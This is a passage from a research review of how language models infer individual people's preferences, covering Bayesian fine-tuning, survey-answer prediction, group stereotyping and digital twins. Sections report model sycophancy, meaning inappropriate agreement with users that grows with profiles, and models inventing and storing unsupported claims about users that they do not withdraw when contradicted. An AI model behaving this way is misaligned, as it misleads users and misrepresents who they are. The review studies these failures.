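The Bayesian Assistant gained 23 points between the first round and the fifth. Llama 3 70B gained 13, and most of the other models hardly improved. Gemma 2 9B didn't improve when it was given 30 rounds instead of five, or when it was prompted to reason step by step. The version without instruction tuning did no better, so post-training doesn't seem to be the cause of this model's weak performance.

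Gemma 2 9B was not choosing at random, although its score of 37% was close to chance. When Qiu and colleagues looked only at simulated users whose preferences matched those of real people, its accuracy was around 60%. Accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's preferences and the model's prior, with distances running up to about 2. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), a later summary of the work, describes untuned models as often falling back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

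Most of the simulated users are unlike typical travellers. Every combination of weights is equally common, so 490 of the 624 want at least one of a higher price, a longer journey or more stops. A model that recommends what most people like will fail many of them. This is excusable in the first round, but if the model still fails them after five rounds of corrections, its prior is overriding their preferences. The evidence here is more direct than in the labelling experiments because the ideal posterior is known. Qiu and colleagues closely examined one case in which the user's preferences were far from Gemma's prior, and both Gemma and the Bayesian Assistant began badly. The Bayesian Assistant recovered within a few rounds, while Gemma still gave high probability to preferences that the user's choices had ruled out.

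But a prior that outweighs the evidence explains only part of Gemma's errors. The researchers also put the Bayesian Assistant's conclusions about the user into Gemma's prompt in words, so Gemma no longer had to infer the user's preferences, but its recommendations were still right only 38% of the time. Either it could not weigh four features against each other, or it kept recommending its default flight even when told what the user wanted.

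Another test suggests that some models had learned more about the user than their recommendations showed. Qiu and colleagues asked each model to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5, then had a separate program choose flights using those ratings. This raised accuracy after five rounds from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It did not help Qwen 2.5 7B.

These models are old, and none was trained to reason, as many newer ones are. In the protein task of Filbry and colleagues, reasoning brought recent models close to the exact posterior, so a leading model of late 2026 may do much better on the flight task. Scoring only the top choice also misses errors in probability. Without reasoning, recent models in the protein task often named the most likely protein correctly but gave it too much or too little probability. Such a model could score well on the flight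 task and still be poor at deciding when to ask another question.

### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned the three smallest models on 6,240 five-round conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have guessed, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B after five rounds. The last column gives the Bayesian Assistant's score for flights and hotels. For shopping, where no ideal score could be calculated, it gives the score of a Gemma model trained on shopping itself.

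| | Untuned | Tuned on true answers | Tuned on Bayesian guesses | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37% | 61% | 76% | 81% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% | 81% |
| Shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% | 84% |

Llama 3 8B gained about as much on flights, rising from 38% to 75% with Bayesian guesses, and Qwen 2.5 7B rose from 37% to 68%.

The models learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, even though some were wrong, than from the true answers. This is probably because nothing in the first round of the conversation indicates which flight the user wants, so a model trained on the true answer has to imitate a choice it could not have worked out. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from what the user has shown so far. Random mistakes did not help in the same way. Gemma reached only 45% when the researchers replaced 40% of the true answers with wrong ones chosen at random.

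The tuned model also stopped doing worse for users whose preferences were far from its original prior. This may be partly because every kind of user was equally common in its training, which would have flattened the prior. But its accuracy also rose from 57% after the first round to 76% after the fifth, so it had learned to update as well. The teacher's own prior made a fairly small difference. Gemma reached 71% when the teacher began with Gemma's prior and 66% when the teacher began with the opposite prior.

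The hotel and shopping results come from models trained only on flights. The hotel task is similar to the flight task, with four numerical features and the same 624 combinations of weights. The shopping task differs more, because it uses real products with long descriptions, and a user might want a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Untuned models improved with feedback on shopping, Gemma from 46% to 54% and Llama from 50% to 59%, perhaps because noticing the same words in each chosen product is easier than inferring weights from prices and times. The flat scores on flights may therefore understate how much these models learn when preferences show up in words.

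### Beliefs inside the tuned models

A model might match the Bayesian Assistant's choices without estimating what the user wants. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked for such estimates inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained, mainly Gemma 2 9B. They measured how often each model agreed with the Bayesian Assistant, which itself matches the user's choice 81% of the time by the fifth round. The model tuned on Bayesian guesses agreed 84% of the time and the model tuned on true answers 69%, while the untuned model was close to the chance level of one third.

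The two tuned models also made different mistakes. When the Bayesian-tuned model picked a different flight from the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the Assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. For the answer-tuned model, the figures were 48% and 26%. Both models were far too confident, giving their chosen flight an average probability of more than 70%, while the Bayesian Assistant gave its own choice 46%.

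To find out what the language models had inferred about the user, Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from the numbers inside a network. From about the fifteenth of the network's 42 layers, the probes could estimate each of the user's preferences. The researchers measured how far these estimates were from the Bayesian Assistant's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.25 for the Bayesian-tuned model and 0.40 for the answer-tuned one. Treating all preferences as equally likely would give between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature, and the untuned model was hardly better.

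A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's estimates to see whether its recommendations changed accordingly. They averaged the model's internal state across 500 conversations in which the Bayesian Assistant was most confident that the user wanted, say, a long flight, then blended this average into the model's state in other conversations. If the model relies on its estimate, its recommendation should change whenever the Bayesian Assistant's would and otherwise stay the same. Their score weights both cases equally, so a model that never changes its recommendation gets 0.5.

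The Bayesian-tuned model scored 0.77 and the answer-tuned model 0.52. Giving the answer-tuned model the Bayesian-tuned model's estimates raised its score to only 0.61, so poor estimates were not its only weakness. Tsvilodub and colleagues also passed the estimates they had read from each model to a program that calculates the best flight exactly. This raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant from 0.69 to 0.78 for the answer-tuned model, but only from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayesian-tuned one. The Bayesian-tuned model was already using nearly everything it had inferred, while the answer-tuned model had inferred things about the user that its recommendations did not reflect.

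The interventions provide weaker evidence than the exact calculation. They altered layers and words chosen because they worked on the Bayesian-tuned model, which may have put the other model at a disadvantage. The effect was also smaller in Llama 3.1 8B and close to zero in Qwen 2.5 7B.

These results suggest a fifth possible explanation for a prediction that doesn't change. A model may correctly update its estimate of the person but then make a recommendation that doesn't depend on it. Neither more answers nor a better prior would fix this. *BayesBench* (2026) found a similar gap when models had to infer a user's type from film ratings. Larger models identified the type more accurately as ratings accumulated, but models still had difficulty using this to make accurate predictions for new films.

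One remedy is to make the model write down its estimate of the user's preferences before it chooses. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the Bayesian Assistant's estimates without any recommendations, it described users well but chose the right flight only 55% of the time. Training on both estimates and recommendations raised this to 78%. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) extends the approach to film recommendations, using training examples that state the estimated weights and then a score for every candidate film, so the model only has to pick the film it scored highest.

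### When the examples fit two explanations

In the flight task, more choices eventually separate one possible user from another. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) deliberately prevents this by showing models a user's choices between two AI assistants that differ in both a value and a surface feature. For example, a user always picks the assistant that avoids harm and gives frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and gives few updates. The user may care about avoiding harm or may just like frequent updates. The test question then swaps the surface features, so the model has to predict whether the user would pick an assistant that avoids harm but gives few updates or one that corrects past errors and gives frequent updates.

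The benchmark has 11 values, among them justice, honesty and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address. Human raters mostly agreed that the surface features were shallow. The models tested were Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, three sizes of GPT-4.1, and Llama 3 8B and 70B. Across about 105,000 answers, the models followed the value 30% of the time. GPT-4.1 mini did so least often, at 23%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash most often, at 40%.

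It would be natural to conclude that the models gave the examples too little weight, but more weight would have changed nothing. Each example is as probable if the user cares about the value as it is if they care about the surface feature, so its likelihood ratio is 1. After any number of examples,

posterior odds = prior odds × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = prior odds

The models scored 0.31 with five examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40, as this predicts. The score therefore measures which explanation a model favours when the examples fit more than one. These models took the choices to be about updates or forms of address. A model that learned perfectly from the examples but started with the same expectation would make the same predictions, with the same confidence after 40 examples as after five.

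It is harder to say whether those predictions are wrong. The flight user has weights that determine the right answer to every question, but the benchmark's user has only a record of choices, which doesn't determine what they would do when the value and the surface feature conflict. Scoring the value-aligned choice as correct assumes that people's values matter more to them than surface features do, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable. They also did not give people the main test, so there is no human score to compare with 30%.

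A follow-up on a smaller set of questions is better evidence that the models were making a mistake. The prompt settled which explanation to use by telling the models to follow the user's underlying values if these conflicted with shallow preferences, and the examples showed which value the user favoured. The average still rose only to 33%, and asking for step-by-step reasoning without this instruction lowered it to 25%. When the researchers instead told models which value a user held, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time. The researchers conclude that models have trouble inferring the value from the choices. That is plausible, but that test also had no examples to suggest a competing surface feature, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

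The models followed a value more often if they rated it as uncommon or as distinct from other values. Tradition had the highest score, at 51%, and honesty had one of the lowest. Perhaps most descriptions of an assistant sound honest, so a preference for honesty has little effect on the choices. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the earlier point that a minority preference is easier to learn if it matches a recognisable pattern.

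Preference elicitation therefore needs questions that separate the possible explanations. Suppose a model gives a 30% probability to the value and 70% to the surface feature, and that 90% of the time, people choose according to whichever one they care about. If a single question sets the two against each other and the user sides with the value, the likelihood ratio is 9 and the value's probability rises to 79%, which 40 of the benchmark's examples could not achieve.

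### What simulated users leave out

Each simulated traveller's preferences are one of 624 combinations of weights, and the Bayesian Assistant's hypotheses include all of them. A real traveller may accept a stop only if it saves $200, or want early flights on weekdays and late ones at weekends. No set of four fixed weights describes either rule. The flight task includes many unusual combinations of weights, but it doesn't include preferences like these, so it can't show what a model does when the right explanation is missing from its hypotheses.

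Real people are also inconsistent. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 people to state their preferences for the four features and then to follow those preferences in five choices, each among three flights. Their choices matched their stated preferences only 60% of the time. The Bayesian Assistant assumes that people choose consistently, so a single slip can make it rule out a person's true preferences permanently. When simulated users chose the wrong flight between 10% and 60% of the time, the Bayesian-tuned Gemma did better than the Bayesian Assistant it had learned from.

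The untuned models, which did badly with simulated users, did well with these 500 people from the start because most people want cheap flights, but they did not improve as they saw more choices. On recommendations scored against people's stated preferences, the untuned Gemma began ahead of the tuned versions and then got worse with each round of feedback, while the Bayesian-tuned version improved and finished first. This version had lost some useful knowledge of what people usually want because it was trained on types of user that were all equally common, and it needed a few choices from each person to make up for that.

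## Predicting real people's survey answers

Studies of real people have no ideal posterior to compare a model against, so researchers show the model some of a person's survey answers, or traits such as age and education, and score its predictions of answers it hasn't seen. To conclude that the model has learned something about the person, they need its predictions to be more accurate than the ones it makes without any of the person's answers, and ideally also more accurate than predictions from a table of how people usually answer.

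Many of these studies use the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about religion, politics, trust, work and family. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, turned 253 of its questions into statements such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 people, they showed a model between 50 and 200 of the person's statements and asked it to predict the person's choices on 39 other questions. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions. The broad version merges answer options that lean the same way, and the exact version keeps them separate.

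| | Broad answers | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 45.4% | 27.9% |
| GPT-4o, no information | 54.8% | 33.1% |
| GPT-4o, demographic traits only | 60.3% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4o, 200 statements | 63.5% | 35.6% |
| Most common answer worldwide | 65.0% | 48.7% |
| Most common answer among similar respondents | 73.7% | 59.5% |

Giving GPT-4o 200 statements from a person raised its accuracy on broad answers by almost nine points, and the first 50 provided about two thirds of that gain. It was still slightly less accurate than a baseline that always gives the world's most common answer, which none of the ten models tested beat. GPT-4o started ten points below this baseline, so much of its difficulty came from a poor prior about the population.

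The last row shows that the answers contained more information than GPT-4o extracted. The method in that row finds the people whose answers overlap most with those of the person being predicted and takes a vote among them. It had the advantage of using about 92,000 other people's answers to the held-out questions, but it still reached 70.4% with only 1,600 people. Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on other people's answers, which raised its accuracy from 54.3% to 74.7%.

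The gains varied by topic. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% to 73% on religious values but stayed at 58% on economic values. If someone says that God is very important in their life, several of their other answers about religion are easy to predict, but views on competition and income equality are less closely related to each other. GPT-4o may also have improved partly by learning from the statements how survey respondents usually answer. Giving it 200 statements from a different respondent would have tested this.

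Similar wording between questions can also make a model's predictions look more insightful than they are. In *LLMs as survey respondents*, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026) compared three language models with a simple program that predicts a person's answer from their answer to the most similarly worded question. They used two surveys, on automated vehicles and light electric vehicles. The language models mostly did better than the program, but their lead shrank when they were given fewer of a person's answers, and in one survey it disappeared. This is discouraging because answers are normally sparse in value elicitation, though two transport surveys are narrow evidence.

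### Newer models

The task is still hard for models newer than GPT-4o. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash part of a person's record and asked the models to predict the withheld answers. The records came from 29 sources, including the World Values Survey, personality questionnaires and people's own writing. The three models averaged between 39.3% and 41.8%. Qwen3.6 35B averaged 38.2% before Ye and colleagues trained it on such records and 50.4% afterwards.

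These scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's because the questions and the number of options differ. They also don't show how much the models learned from each person's record, because there is no baseline in which the models saw none of that person's answers. The trained model led its best rival by 9.7 points on sources it had trained on, but by only 2.1 points on four questionnaires it hadn't trained on. Its main advantage was probably a better prior, meaning knowledge of how people tend to answer particular questionnaires.

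One constructed example from the same study shows how a prior can dominate a model's predictions until one more piece of evidence changes them sharply. The researchers wrote notes about a person's habits and replaced three disorganised habits with organised ones, one at a time. Before the first replacement and after each one, the models predicted how much the person would enjoy maintaining employee records, from 1 to 5. The trained model's prediction rose steadily, from 2.3 to 2.9, 3.6 and 4.4. The original Qwen model predicted 1.1, 1.1, 1.3 and then 5.0. Two organised habits out of three had almost no visible effect on its predictions, which looks like the S-shaped curve of Bigelow and colleagues. The example covers only one invented person, so it doesn't establish how common this pattern is.

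### When a group stands in for the person

Many products have data on a user's age, country or job before they have any on the user's values. Such traits are legitimate evidence, but they are often weak. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, asked four models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, to answer as people with given traits. They compared the predictions with a lookup table of the most common answers among real people with the same traits. On questions from the US General Social Survey, the best models tied with the table. On the World Values Survey, the table was right 39% of the time, and all four models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

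Chen and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers depends on which group people belong to. Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Some exaggeration is inevitable when a model gives one best guess for each person, because it tends to give people with the same traits the same answer. But the models also exaggerated group differences when they gave a probability for every option.

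In Bayesian terms, these models give a trait far too large a likelihood ratio. If the correct ratio is 1.5 and a model uses 20, the model's odds are about 13 times too high. A person who differs from their group then has to give about four extra answers, each with a ratio of 2, to cancel the error.

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 55 questions for each of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. The models first answered with no information about the person, then with a profile listing traits such as age, education, occupation and continent. The profile improved the average correlation between the model's answers and the person's for five of the seven models. Llama 3.1 70B improved most, from 0.34 to 0.61, and GPT-5.1 rose from 0.58 to 0.61. The correlation fell slightly for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

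The researchers then checked whether the answers had moved towards the person or towards the person's group. They defined the centre of a group, such as people of similar age, as the group's median answer to each question. A person counts as homogenised if

‖model's answers − group centre‖ < ‖person's answers − group centre‖

where ‖ ‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance, calculated across all 55 questions. The homogenisation rate is the share of people for whom this holds, averaged over six traits. If another member of the group supplies the answers instead of the model, the rate is about 50%.

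A model that gives everyone bland, middling answers will also be close to every group's centre, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that a model relies on the group. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran a permutation test, shuffling the group labels among the 1,000 people 10,000 times and recalculating the rate each time. If a person's own group made no difference, the real labels would produce a rate much like the shuffled ones. Five models had rates higher than at least 95% of the shuffled ones for all six traits: Llama 3.1 70B (55%), QwQ 32B (67%), DeepSeek-V3 (80%), GPT-5.1 (81%) and Qwen2.5 72B (83%). These were the same five models whose average agreement had improved.

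The test shows that group membership matters, but not how much of the pull it explains. Qwen2.5 7B had a rate of 69% even though it passed the test for only three traits, so a model can have a rate well above 50% mostly by giving middling answers.

The comparison with 50% is also harsher than it looks, because a randomly chosen member of a group is not trying to predict anyone. If a model is given only someone's group, its best guess for each question is the group's typical answer, and always giving that answer would produce a homogenisation rate close to 100%. The rates of 55% to 83% show that a better average score can come entirely from better knowledge of groups, and that a product which personalises by traits will give most people answers closer to the group's typical view than their own views are. The rates don't show that these models failed to use anybody's answers, since the profiles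 contained none.

A small trial with GPT-5.1 came closest to testing whether a group stereotype can override a person's own answers. Zhong and colleagues added statements drawn from the person's real answers to the profile, for instance that the user strongly values family. The homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, even though the added detail might have been expected to make the model's answers more individual. The model may have taken the statements as further signs of what kind of person this was. The result is a warning sign, but it doesn't show that the stereotype overrode the person's answers, because many such statements are typical of the person's group anyway and the rate doesn't measure whether the predictions became less accurate.

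### The same traits spread through a conversation

The researchers also replaced the profile with a conversation in which the same traits came up naturally, with GPT-5 playing the user. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short course would raise his pay fastest. The average homogenisation rate across the seven models fell from 66% to 44%, and the rate fell for every model. The table shows how the rate changed with the length of the conversation for 200 users asking for career advice.

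| | Profile | One turn | Three turns | Five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.7% | 61.6% | 56.8% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.9% | 77.3% | 73.7% | 72.9% |

The reversal was sudden for GPT-5.1, gradual for DeepSeek-V3 and slight for Qwen2.5 72B. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a compact list of traits evokes a group stereotype, while a longer conversation presents the traits alongside details about an individual.

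However, predictions can move away from the group without moving closer to the person. The average correlation between GPT-5.1's predictions and people's real answers was 0.58 with no information, 0.61 with the profile, and 0.54 and 0.57 after conversations about careers and investments, respectively. It therefore predicted people's answers slightly worse after a conversation than when it knew nothing about them. DeepSeek-V3 also fell below its starting point. This makes sense because the simulated users were based on traits alone. GPT-5 invented the extra details, so they contained no evidence about what the real person valued.

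The answers of three of four models moved clearly away from the group centres in a test with 80 real conversations from PRISM, a collection of people's chats with language models. Here the extra details were genuine, but the researchers measured only the distance from the group, not whether the answers were closer to what these people believed.

### Filling in a person from three facts

A model can also add traits that nobody mentioned. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people. One person, for example, was a software engineer in Seattle who went rock climbing last weekend and whose cat knocked over the coffee. The models then wrote texts for these people, such as a dating profile or a description of their home. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted every claim about the person by how well the three facts supported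 it. When the only options were acceptable and unsupported, it agreed with a human checker on 95% of a sample of claims.

Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported, with 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and 39% for GPT-5.5. On average, 10.5% of claims were stereotypes, such as giving the engineer a modern, functional apartment, and 31.1% had no basis. Some tasks practically required invention. The models made unsupported claims 58% of the time when asked to describe a home they had no information about, compared with 27% when they chose a birthday present. The results show what models write when a request requires more information than they have, which may differ from what they would infer if asked directly.

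Unsupported claims made up 37% of the models' claims about people who defied expectations, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and can deadlift 500 pounds, and 45% of their claims about people who fitted a stereotype. All 12 models had a lower share for the people who defied expectations. An unusual fact seems to reduce the models' reliance on stereotypes, but not eliminate it.

Inventions like these matter more if a system stores them. In a pilot with two invented people, each model updated a memory of the user over eight rounds of conversation. By the end, GPT-5.5 had stored an average of 125 inferred attributes. Sun and colleagues found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept a note about an "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The instructions encouraged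 models to accumulate entries by telling them to keep old ones unless a new message directly contradicted them. Two people are also far too few to estimate how common the problem is.

A model risks counting its prior twice. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to a user liking modern furniture and stores this preference as a fact. If it later treats the note as something the user said, with a likelihood ratio of 9, the probability rises to 93% although the user has said nothing. The user's real answers then have to outweigh this unsupported increase.

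### Rarer and more specific groups

How useful a group is as a starting point depends on how accurately the model estimates the group's views. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, had people and models estimate what share of a group would find an online comment toxic. The models did well on broad groups. For women, a single estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgments. One person's judgment is a noisy estimate of the views of millions, and the models' estimates varied very little.

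The advantage weakened for smaller groups. Amin and colleagues tested GPT-OSS 120B on a dataset in which more than 100 people rated the safety of each chatbot conversation. The model's error rose steadily as groups became more specific, for instance from college graduates to college-educated Black women. It was also generally higher for racial groups that make up a smaller share of the population. People were significantly better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgments of the same comment would differ.

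The researchers attribute the growing error to sparse or stereotyped training text. That is plausible, but part of the increase could come from sampling error. If opinion is evenly split, the average of 100 raters is typically off by about 5 percentage points, and the average of 10 by about 16, so even a perfect model would appear to do worse on a group with few raters.

Even an accurate group average is only a prior for any one member's answers, and averages for rare groups are often inaccurate. An idiosyncratic person is the extreme case because they are in effect a group of one.

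### Do models yield too readily?

One objection is that language models are known for the opposite fault, sycophancy, which is a tendency to side with the user even when they shouldn't. Personal information seems to make it worse. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that placing a matching user profile before a question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that demographic information alone made Qwen3 235B more open to a user's opinion in a debate. However, *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that context about the user did not increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1.

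A model that tends to agree with people can still ignore what they want, because agreeing with someone and understanding them are different abilities. Ben, from the earlier example, wants the endings of long films revealed and those of short films hidden. He says that twist endings are overrated, and the model agrees. He mentions that he is retired, and it recommends gentle comedies. Then it reveals the ending of a short film, although he has already turned down two such endings. Agreeing with Ben took no inference, because his opinion was in the prompt. The model chose the comedies from a single cue and a stereotype. To know to hide the short film's ending, it would have had to compare several of his answers and find the rule that connects them.

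*ExpertIVS* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can reproduce a person's stated views quite faithfully and still be poor at inferring the rest. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write profiles of 480 people from their answers to the World Values Survey, then fill in the survey on their behalf. When the profile covered all of a person's answers, the model gave an answer in the right range 91% of the time. When the profile left out one whole area of values, accuracy on questions about that area was about 57%, which was still 5 points better than with profiles in the style of Jiang and colleagues.

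The objection does rule out training a model to defer to users more as a simple remedy. This would probably make the model agree with Ben's opinions more often without helping it find his rule, and it could make the model worse at correcting his mistakes. But *From Preference Data to Personalization* points out that following a real preference is not sycophancy. The model should hide the ending if Ben wants it hidden, and still correct him if he gets the year of the film wrong.

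### How far people contradict themselves

Every accuracy score in these studies treats a person's recorded answer as the truth, but people often answer differently when asked again. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) describes Twin-2K-500, a dataset in which 2,058 Americans repeated 17 tasks in a later session. Researchers use it to build "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person from several hundred of their answers. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins predicted 71.7% of answers correctly, which was 87.7% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. That rate was therefore about 82%.

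Park and colleagues had earlier made a similar comparison for 1,052 Americans, mostly using long interviews. Their twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 86% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Relative scores like these make the models look much better than raw scores do, but they can mislead in two ways. First, a model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose a person has a settled view on each yes-or-no question and expresses it 90% of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that knew the settled views would be right 90% of the time. Second, a model can get a high relative score by predicting what most people say. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) therefore compares predictions with the answer frequencies of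 other respondents, which require no information about the person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins' answers to questions about thinking styles had much the same average as people's but varied less from person to person, possibly because the model was drifting back to its own average.

Inconsistency matters most for unusual answers. Suppose 95% of people hold one view, 5% hold the opposite, and everyone expresses their real view 90% of the time. About 14% will give the minority answer, but only a third of those will hold the minority view. The rest hold the majority view, and most of them will give the majority answer next time. A model that predicts the majority answer for the whole 14% is wrong according to the survey, but right about the settled views of two thirds of them. Nobody can tell which of these people the model has overridden without a second round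 of answers, which the World Values Survey studies didn't have.

People also answer a survey in one sitting, which can make their answers more consistent than they would be over a year, and they may choose answers that sound respectable. A survey records how they rate honesty or competition in the abstract, not what they would want from an assistant when the two conflict. It also limits them to fixed options. Someone who thinks tax evasion is wrong unless the government is corrupt has to pick a number from 1 to 10, so the model never receives the condition that distinguishes their view.

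## The same answers given to a model and to a separate statistical learner

Nobody can calculate an ideal posterior for a real person, but researchers can give the person's answers to both the language model and a separate statistical learner, a program that estimates preferences from data by a fixed mathematical rule. If the learner predicts the person's preferences better than the model does, the answers contained information that the model did not use. If it doesn't, the result shows little, because both may have missed the same information.

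A statistical learner can also outperform a language model because it started with a better prior. That may explain much of the learner's lead over GPT-4o in the study by Jiang and colleagues. A fairer test would give both the same prior.

Handa and colleagues came close to this in 2024 by dividing the work. GPT-4 named ten features that might matter to someone choosing news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. A Bayesian model then estimated how much each person cared about each feature, chose the comparison it expected to learn most from, and updated after every choice. GPT-4 put the comparisons into words and later identified the features of real articles. If θ is a person's list of weights and φ(a) lists the features of article a, the probability that they choose a over b is

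p(a over b) = σ(θ·φ(a) − θ·φ(b))

where σ turns log odds into a probability. A difference of 0.7, for instance, means odds of about 2 to 1.

The researchers tested predictions on 15 pairs of New York Times articles, with about 40 people in each condition. When the Bayesian model chose the questions, its own predictions improved more over the conversation than GPT-4's predictions from the transcript. But the score measures improvement from the starting point, which favours the Bayesian model. Its weights all start centred on zero, so it begins by guessing, while GPT-4 may begin with a fair idea of what people like to read. The Bayesian model may therefore have improved more partly because its first predictions were worse.

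### One model's knowledge, updated in two ways

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, compared the two ways of updating on seven collections of people's choices, using Qwen3 32B with its reasoning turned off. They first asked the model for a person's trade-offs in familiar units. Given the profile of a Swiss commuter, for example, it states how many francs she would pay to save an hour. If the answer is 30, a minute is worth half a franc, so a train that is 40 minutes faster is as attractive as one that is 20 francs cheaper. A program converts these figures into weights and treats them as the centre of a bell-shaped prior. As her choices arrive, Bayes' rule updates the weights, with the probability of each option given by

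P(option j) = exp(β·xⱼ) / Σₗ exp(β·xₗ)

where β is her list of weights and xⱼ describes option j.

In the rival method, Qwen predicts the next choice directly from a prompt containing the same profile and choices. Neither method learns from other people's choices, except that the researchers set the width of the prior using 100 other Swiss travellers. This makes the comparison the cleanest of those with real people.

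The table gives the accuracy of two learners before they saw any choices, one with no prior knowledge and one with Qwen's prior. It then shows how long that prior kept the second learner ahead, and how Qwen did when the choices were in its prompt.

| Choices | No prior knowledge | Qwen's prior | Lead once choices arrive | Choices in the prompt instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 62.5% | 2 to 4 points left after 6 choices | Falls further behind |
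| London trips | 21.6% | 61.9% | Gone after 1 choice | Improves about as fast, from a lower start |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 52.3% | 2 to 4 points left after 12 choices | Falls further behind |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 43.6% | Falls to 1 to 3 points | Falls further behind |
| Electric cars, US | 48.5% | 53.5% | Gone after 1 choice | Improves about as fast, from a lower start |
| Beer | 35.1% | 48.2% | Gone after 1 choice | Falls further behind |
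| Credit cards | 51.0% | 62.7% | 2 to 4 points left after 11 choices | Improves about as fast, from a lower start |

On three of the seven, one real choice helped identify the most likely option as much as Qwen's entire prior did, though the prior still improved the probabilities. A model's expectations can therefore lose their influence quickly once a learner updates properly.

Putting the choices in the prompt was never significantly better than updating outside the model, and at worst it was 17 points less accurate. On the four collections where prompting fell further behind, Qwen learned too little from choices that a simple formula could use. On the other three, Qwen's updating kept pace, so even this model does not always fail to update.

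Part of the gap existed before anyone had made a choice. For London trips, Qwen's direct predictions were right 44.1% of the time at that stage, compared with 61.9% for predictions calculated from its own stated trade-offs. Ignored answers can't explain this difference, because there were no answers yet. Qwen's stated trade-offs contained useful information about travellers that its direct predictions did not fully reflect.

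### A prior that is too narrow

Updating outside the model does not help much if the model also sets how confident the prior is. Arcanjo and colleagues asked Qwen for a plausible range around each trade-off and used these ranges as the width of the prior for Swiss travellers. Prediction accuracy started at 66.5% but reached only 70.1% after six choices. With a wider prior that the researchers set themselves, it rose from 62.5% to 72.4%.

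Qwen's own ranges hurt the probabilities more. Log-loss measures the average surprise at what people chose, so lower is better. It fell from 0.853 to 0.624 with the researchers' wider prior, but only from 0.883 to 0.842 with Qwen's ranges. The researchers had to make Qwen's ranges about 16 times wider before the learner updated as quickly as it did with their prior. In the simplest case, where each answer is a noisy measurement of one quantity, a prior's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its width, so a prior 16 times too narrow gets 256 times the weight it should.

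This is the overconfident prior from the film example, measured separately from the updating. Bayes' rule did the updating exactly, but the prior still made the predictions less accurate. Asking Qwen the same question eight times and using the spread of its replies also gave a prior that was much too narrow. A model can give nearly the same estimate every time even when it has little information about the person.

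### Survey answers in the prompt or in a profile

With survey data, the separate learner usually studies other respondents first. Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, trained one on the World Values Survey answers of 3,956 people in the US and UK, then tested it on 848 others. The learner converts each statement that a person chose into numbers representing its meaning, and combines them into a profile of 32 numbers, each with an estimate of its uncertainty. It then adjusts the profile μ in 100 small steps to minimise

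error on the person's answers + (λ/2)‖μ − μ₀‖²

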